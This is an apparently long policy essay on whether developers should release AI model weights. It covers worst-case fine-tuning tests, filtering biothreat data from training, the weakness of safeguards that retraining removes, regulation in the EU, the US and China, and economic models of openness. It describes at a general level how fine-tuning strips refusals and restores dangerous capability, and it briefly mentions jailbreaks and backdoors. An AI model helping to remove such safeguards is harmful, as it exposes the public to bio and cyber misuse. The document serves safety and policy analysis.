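OpenAI's reassuring result for hacking is now out of date. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed because it was a poor agent that managed its time badly and gave up too soon, and extra training in hacking did little to fix this. Open-weight models have since become much better agents, and GLM-5.3 has completed multi-stage simulated attacks. A developer that repeated OpenAI's tests on a leading open-weight model today would be more likely to find a reason not to release it.

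### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to make a model that has little dangerous knowledge to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used all the data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

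The filter worked in two steps:

1. A program looked for words on a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

For the strictest version, the team skipped the second step and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the main training data. Even this did not noticeably hurt the model's general abilities.

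The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour. If the cost grew in proportion to the data, filtering 30 trillion tokens would cost about $470,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The team then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards added that way usually failed within a few hundred steps.

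O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless substitute they used for it, together with its test questions, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, but not that of filtering. A legitimate user, such as a bank adapting a model to its own documents, could therefore remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

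However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information given to it as input. Circuit breaking helped with this, and the two methods worked best together, but no combination was effective when testers both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to prevent models from learning dangerous knowledge but not harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse.

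OpenAI's experience suggests that partial filtering achieves little. The company roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. Perhaps a model can learn a subject from half the usual material but not from almost none. The models in the two studies also differ greatly in size, and nobody has published a similar test of thorough filtering on a model as large as Kimi K3.

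Filtering training data is harder to use against hacking. A developer can remove most papers on dangerous viruses from its training data and still sell a good coding model, but much of the knowledge a hacker needs is also needed to program well. Shared filters could therefore lower the risk from biology while doing little about cyberattacks, which are people's main worry about GLM-5.3.

### Meta's tests for Muse Spark Open

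Meta's release decision involved a much larger model than the one in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had extra safety training, that Meta evaluated it for the most severe risks, and that it met the thresholds in Meta's own scaling framework. The announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results and says a full evaluation report will follow.

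The extra training was meant to make the model more resistant to misuse when it runs without the guardrails of Meta's own services, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's PyTorch team, which wrote the post, calls the result "a top open source choice for safety". The aim is reasonable because Meta had judged the earlier, closed Muse Spark acceptable partly because of safeguards in its deployment, which a downloaded model doesn't include.

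Retraining could still remove the refusals. According to the same post, TorchTitan, a free training tool, supports fine-tuning Muse Spark Open from the first day. Most people will use it for ordinary work, such as adapting the model to a company's code. Given this support, Meta should expect people to change the model, and should test changed versions as OpenAI did.

Meta tested the closed Muse Spark both before and after applying protections. Tests without protections are a good start for an open release, since they show what the model can do without them. They don't show how much more it could do after specialist training. To support Meta's decision, the full report would need to include test results from after such training and the score that would have stopped the release.

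### Why companies share too little, and why they might share more

Safety tools have the same funding problem as other public goods. If a lab spends $5 million on a better biology filter, most of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk, and customers rarely choose a model because of its filter. Testing also carries risks for the developer, since a test may produce bad news just before a launch and the written result could help someone sue later.

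Companies can also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed list of what they removed could help an attacker find the missing material, and a public classifier lets attackers practise evading it. OpenAI described its gpt-oss tests only in general terms and kept the altered models private. Still, developers could share more than they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked.

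A closed developer gives up less by sharing a safety test than by sharing fast serving software, because the test does not help rivals cut their prices. If other companies adopt the test, it becomes a standard that the developer's models already meet and its staff know how to use. This could amount to the "regulatory capture" that David Sacks complains of if the standard favors closed models and is expensive for small open developers to meet. That criticism applies less to a test that anyone can run for free than to one that requires a large compliance department.

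Sharing safety tools can also help a developer's reputation, especially after an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. One company's accident can also bring new rules or lost trust for every developer. Suppose a serious incident anywhere in the industry would cost a closed developer $500 million, and a shared tool lowers the yearly chance of one from 10% to 9%. The tool would then be worth $5 million a year to that developer, even if only its competitors used it.

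This reasoning is weaker when the accident involves an open-weight model, because a closed developer could gain from it. Some frightened customers might move to Claude or ChatGPT, and a government might restrict open releases. Closed developers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to share tools that prevent accidents in all kinds of model than to share tools that make open-weight models safer. OpenAI has released both open-weight and closed models, so it has more reason than Anthropic to work on tools for open-weight models.

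Filtering is partly an exception because closed developers can use it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could leave dual-use biology out of a model and give trusted scientists access to that information through a separate database. An open-weight developer can't control access this way, but it could use the same filter.

### False assurance

Critics worry that safety tools will mostly help companies look responsible. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* made this complaint about Llama in 2024. Meta advertised a safety layer for its open models, but users had to download and install it separately. Meta's researchers had found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious requests up to 26% of the time in their tests. They expected whoever deployed the model to add guardrails, but someone planning an attack had no reason to do so.

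The complaint applies equally to gpt-oss-safeguard if a developer cites it as a reason to release a dangerous model. It applies much less to OpenAI's worst-case tests, where the company assumes that the safeguards are gone. A developer can avoid false assurance by counting only protections that survive download when it decides whether to release weights, and by limiting credit for classifiers to decisions about its own hosted service.

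Good tools could still increase total harm by encouraging more releases. If developers release ten models a year and each causes $20 million of harm, the total is $200 million. If shared tools cut the harm from each model to $14 million, but developers then feel safe enough to release fifteen, the total rises to $210 million. The five extra models may well be worth more than $10 million to everyone else, so this outcome is not necessarily bad. But safer individual releases would not be enough to show that the tools had succeeded.

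Comparing a new model with existing ones can also mislead, because many small increases in danger add up. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of danger. Özcan and colleagues want common thresholds for the same reason.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, replies that people expect too much of safeguards built into models. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can repair software, and companies that make DNA can check their orders. The commentary argues for open release by default, with better shared tests and, if necessary, outside evaluation before release. This is a good argument for spending on other defences, but it is less persuasive for releasing any particular model, because the commentary also claimed that the best models gave attackers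 only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to believe after the tests of GLM-5.3 than it was in August 2025.

### What would count as a changed decision

OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, and Meta also ran tests before a release, but both companies might have released the same models without the tests. Z.ai's two-week delay is better evidence that safety work can affect release timing. It doesn't show that a shared tool caused the delay, or that Z.ai would have kept the weights private if the results had been worse.

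The clearest evidence that shared safety tools change release decisions would be a developer that announced a release date and a maximum score on a shared test, exceeded that score, and then withheld the weights or retrained the model until it passed. An outside body would need to hold the plan and the results so that the developer could not quietly change the threshold. There should also be cases where a good result led a hesitant developer to release, since otherwise the test might only be adding delay.

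An experiment could measure how shared safety tools affect careless developers. A public institute could offer free worst-case testing and a ready-made biology filter to a random half of the small laboratories that apply, and give the other half the same help a year later. It would record which laboratories released weights during that year, what they changed before release, and how long they waited. Independent testers would then retrain every released model in the same way and measure its dangerous knowledge.

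If the laboratories with early help released about as many models as the others, but with less recoverable knowledge, the tools would have made releases safer without changing how often they happened. If those laboratories released more models that were just as dangerous, the critics would be right that the tools give false assurance. The most convincing evidence that the tests affected decisions would be a few cases in which laboratories with early help had planned to release a model but decided not to after seeing the results.

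## How rules change the release decision

A laboratory can ignore a free safety test unless a law requires it. Governments have to decide which models such a law should cover, and people disagree about whether that should depend on what a model can do, whether its weights are public, or which country it comes from.

Amodei's proposal would base mandatory testing on a model's capabilities. A model that can only summarise emails can do little harm even if everyone has it, while one that can write working browser attacks is dangerous whether its developer sells access or gives the model away.

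Other people think it matters in itself whether a model's weights are public. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that users can often easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. That could justify stricter duties for open models, though Hedlin mainly wants the US government to make safer open models a national priority. Supporters of lighter duties reply that outsiders can inspect and test public weights, and that small developers can't afford much paperwork.

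The argument for judging models by their country of origin is mostly about China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* objects that Chinese developers must follow Beijing's laws and content rules, and cites tests in which their models were easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. A regulator could test each model for most of these faults, wherever it came from. Origin is a better reason for caution about faults that tests may miss, such as a hidden backdoor.

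A rule can combine these approaches, for example by using capability to decide which models need attention and openness to decide which safeguards count.

### A game with an openness threshold

Some rules reward openness instead of restricting it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies when such rules work. It describes a game between a general developer, which owns a model, and a specialist, which adapts the model for a particular use.

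1. A regulator announces a threshold, θ, on a scale of openness from 0 to 1, and a penalty, p, for developers whose models fall below it.
2. The general developer and the specialist agree on δ, the general developer's share of the revenue it can still charge for.
3. The general developer chooses an openness level, ω.
4. The specialist pays to improve the model from its starting performance, α₀, to a final performance, α₁. Their revenue equals α₁.

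The general developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where it pays p only if ω is below θ. The constant ε is the value of the reputation it gets from openness, and c is the cost of running the model. Preparing an open release costs α₀ω, so it costs more for a better model. The specialist pays (α₁ − α₀)²/ω to improve the model, which means that improvement is cheaper when the model is more open.

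Suppose ε is 0.1, c is 0.05, the threshold is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.05. The first two columns below are the paper's example. The third uses the paper's equations for a stronger model, with revenue split evenly.

| | Weak model, no rule | Weak model, with the rule | Strong model, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting performance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Openness chosen | Near 0 | 0.6 | Near 0 |
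| Final performance | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1 |
| General developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.40 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 | 0.50 |

For the weak model, the rule changes the release decision and both companies gain. They agree to give the general developer 97% of the revenue it can charge for. At that share, keeping the model closed would earn the general developer 0.092 before the penalty and 0.042 after it, so it opens the model and earns 0.058. Without the penalty, it would keep the model closed, so the specialist would never agree to a 97% share.

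For the strong model, the developer earns 0.40 by staying closed and paying the penalty. If it opened the model to 0.6, it would lose 0.30, mainly because preparing the release costs 0.6. Even if the specialist let the developer have all the revenue it could charge for, the developer would lose 0.08. A larger penalty wouldn't lead it to open the model either, because with an even split, any penalty above 0.45 makes the developer withdraw the model.

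The assumed cost of preparing a release may be far too high, since uploading a file costs little. Even if preparation were free, the developer would earn only 0.30 by opening, so a penalty of 0.05 would be too small, but 0.16 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues also find that a strong developer may meet a lower threshold even though doing so lowers its payoff, and they recommend adjusting the penalty to the model's performance. Their game leaves out misuse and competing developers, so it can't show whether the extra openness is worth having.

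### The EU's lighter duties

The EU's AI Act resembles the game because it exempts developers of some open models from some paperwork. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model counts as free and open-source can skip the first two, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

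A model counts as open only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data. Singapore's framework is much more demanding because, as Qiu and colleagues note, it expects developers to release everything needed to retrain the model from scratch.

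In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excludes models from the AI Act's open-source exemptions if their licences forbid commercial use, set limits based on the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. DeepSeek's MIT-style terms and the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss should qualify. The licences on Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open probably don't, because they have revenue thresholds, although anyone may download both models.

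The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with 42 billion active weights, like Muse Spark Open, would pass the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Above the threshold, a developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, whether or not it publishes the weights.

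Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period does not cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

The exemption probably changes few decisions about release. If the documentation costs $3 million a year, skipping it would raise the hypothetical entrant laboratory's gain from $20 million to $23 million and reduce the API seller's loss from $450 million to only $447 million. Moonshot would also be unlikely to give up its income from large hosts to avoid the documentation.

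### Washington, from July to December

American officials argued mainly about where models came from. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report from July, describes officials looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations. The pressure increased on 21 July, when Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Three days later, the industry letter warned about "premature restrictions" (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight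 models*, 2026).

The government had by then used its strongest measure against an American company, whose model Fable 5 it suspended in June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the order came in an unpublished letter. A second letter on 26 June made an exception for "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The government could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2 in this way, because Z.ai had released it with open weights in June.

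In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August the White House told American developers that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The article calls this a setback for Amodei's testing proposal. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

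The government probably lost little information by excluding these models. Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer, and CAISI can download an open-weight model without asking, as it did with GLM-5.3. But it can download the model no earlier than anyone else, so defenders get no extra time to prepare.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would promote the use of American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the bill "advanced" on 1 September, which could mean a vote in committee or by the whole House. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill similarly. As far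 as is known, it had not become law by early December.

The threatened sanctions had not led to an Entity List decision by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower steps, including procurement bans and technical defences against distillation. In November the congressional advisory commission recommended limits on sensitive uses, which also fall well short of a general ban.

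### China's licences for weights

The Chinese government has proposed more direct control over the release of weights. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to leading models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list.

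ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line.
- The model has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to lose the EU exemption. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max already meet the second condition.

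China's commerce ministry says it wants to encourage open release. Its proposed export controls would give developers automatic licences to open-source AI technology and require no licence for foreign use through an API or app, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. A German company could therefore keep the Kimi weights it has and use Moonshot's API, but its access to the next model's weights would depend on how automatic the licences were in practice.

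Of China's new AI export controls, only an interim registration requirement is in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The law firm Akin wrote on 20 November, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the wider controls as a proposal on 3 December.

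In ChinaTalk's view, the draft gives developers a reason to publish weights sooner, because weights published before the final rules would stay exempt. Moonshot did not clearly hurry. It waited about as long to publish K3.1 Pro's weights as it had to publish K3's.

Some Chinese AI companies show signs of caution. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models. The proposed ban gave the companies a reason to do so, because it would prohibit exports of some AI-driven attack technology outright. But it may have had little to do with either decision, since Alibaba had kept models closed before and Tencent's chief scientist has said that he worries about real harm from AI hacking.

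### Which terms the measures move

In the release condition, R covers only the extra cost of releasing weights. A duty that costs open and closed developers the same amount therefore does not affect the choice between releasing weights and keeping them closed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Term it moves |
|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for smaller open models | In force | Lowers R |
| EU duties above 10²⁵ operations | In force | Raise R if risks are harder to reduce once weights are public |
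| Mandatory testing in the United States | Proposed by Amodei | Raises R, because open models get no credit for removable safeguards |
| Liability for what others do with a model | Proposed | Raises R |
| Public computing for open developers | Partly available | Raises G if release is a condition |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill | Raises G for American developers |
| Restrictions on Chinese models | No general US ban | Protect M for American developers |
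| Chinese registration and licences | Registration in force, licences proposed | Raise R |

Liability would make developers consider more of the harm they cause, but its effect on past releases is easy to exaggerate. In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, members of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz blame proposals such as California's SB 1047 for discouraging American open models. They say the bill would have required developers to control what others did with their models. But Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while the legislature was considering the bill, and the governor vetoed it that September. Fear of later laws may still have influenced smaller companies.

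Public computing raises G only if the government makes release a condition of using it. Otherwise it lowers the cost of training, and the developer can still keep the model closed. The Manhattan Institute proposes a similar exchange that needs no public money. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. They would get it only if they agreed to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The invented API seller would need to value that protection at more than $450 million a year to release its main model, but a much smaller benefit could justify releasing an older model that earns little.

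Restrictions on Chinese models could make American developers less open. Suppose a ban sends enough customers to the entrant laboratory to raise its margin from $300 million to $350 million. If releasing its weights would lose it 60% of that margin, the ban raises the loss from $180 million to $210 million. That is more than the $200 million it would gain elsewhere, so it stays closed. But some people who had used Qwen or Kimi would look for an American open-weight model. If they raised the laboratory's gain elsewhere to $220 million, release would be profitable again. The result depends on whether the customers who had used Chinese models mainly wanted a cheap API or weights they could control.

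A slow Chinese licensing process would reduce what a developer gains from releasing a model. If a new model attracts attention for six months before a better one replaces it, a three-month wait for permission could halve that gain. A licence granted automatically would have almost no effect on it.

### Protection and exemption

Sacks accuses closed developers of seeking rules that protect them from competition. One can equally accuse open developers, and the companies that sell them chips and hosting, of seeking an exemption from rules their rivals must follow. Both accusations are plausible because each side's preferred policy would help its business.

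A fair way to examine release rules is to ask whether they treat equally dangerous models alike. A ban on every Chinese model would fail this test because it would block a harmless translation model from Beijing but allow the same model from Boston. Exempting open-weight models from testing would also fail, because a model like GLM-5.3 could be released without a review that an equally capable closed model had to pass. Requiring more from an open model can be fair if its safeguards disappear on download and the regulator has shown that the model could do serious harm without them.

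Companies can also answer the accusation by taking a position that could hurt their own interests, as Amodei did over the ban on Chinese models. To go further, Amodei could say exactly how capable a model must be before his rules apply, and Nvidia and Meta could name an independent test result that would make them accept a legal duty to withhold a model's weights.
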